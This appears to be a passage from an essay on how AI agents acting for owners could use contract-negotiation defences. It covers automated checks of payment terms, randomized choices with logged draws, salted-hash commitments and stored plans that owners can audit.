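Nobody seems to have tested these defences on AI agents, so what such an agent could do is a matter of inference.

The easiest defence to automate is the check for ordered terms. If the versions are explicit lists of payments, a program can compare them outcome by outcome, and anyone can repeat the comparison. If the terms are in prose, the agent first has to find every plausible reading, and the check fails if the drafter has hidden one well enough that the agent misses it.

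A program can also randomize, provided the same code makes the draw and carries out the result. A language model that sees the draw before writing its next step can reconsider, just as a person can. A log of the draw and the action would let the owner verify that the agent followed the draw. The agent can reveal its odds, because the hedge secures the same amount against every version. But it must keep the draw private until the terms are fixed.

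The seller can also let the agent check that she fixed the rule before the agent reported. To do this, she publishes a cryptographic hash of the sealed rule before the report. The hash is a short fingerprint that she cannot later match to a different rule. She must hash the rule together with a secret random string, because otherwise the agent could hash each rule on the list and see which one she had sealed. After the report, she reveals the rule and the string, and the agent checks that they produce the published hash. This check doesn't show whether she had a reason to prefer that rule.

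Keeping to a plan suits software for the same reason. An owner can store the plan before any message arrives and later compare the agent's actions with it. The infra-Bayesian agent described earlier also evaluates its plan as a whole and can include random choices in it. But the other party cannot easily confirm any of this, and a client who does not know that an agent will refuse or randomize has no reason to begin with a clear offer.

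An agent cannot apply the legal rules itself, because only a court can decide how to read a term and the owner has to bring the case. But the agent can keep an exact copy of what the other party offered and ask in writing what an unclear term means. The answer may settle the meaning, and if it does not, the owner has evidence that the term was in doubt.
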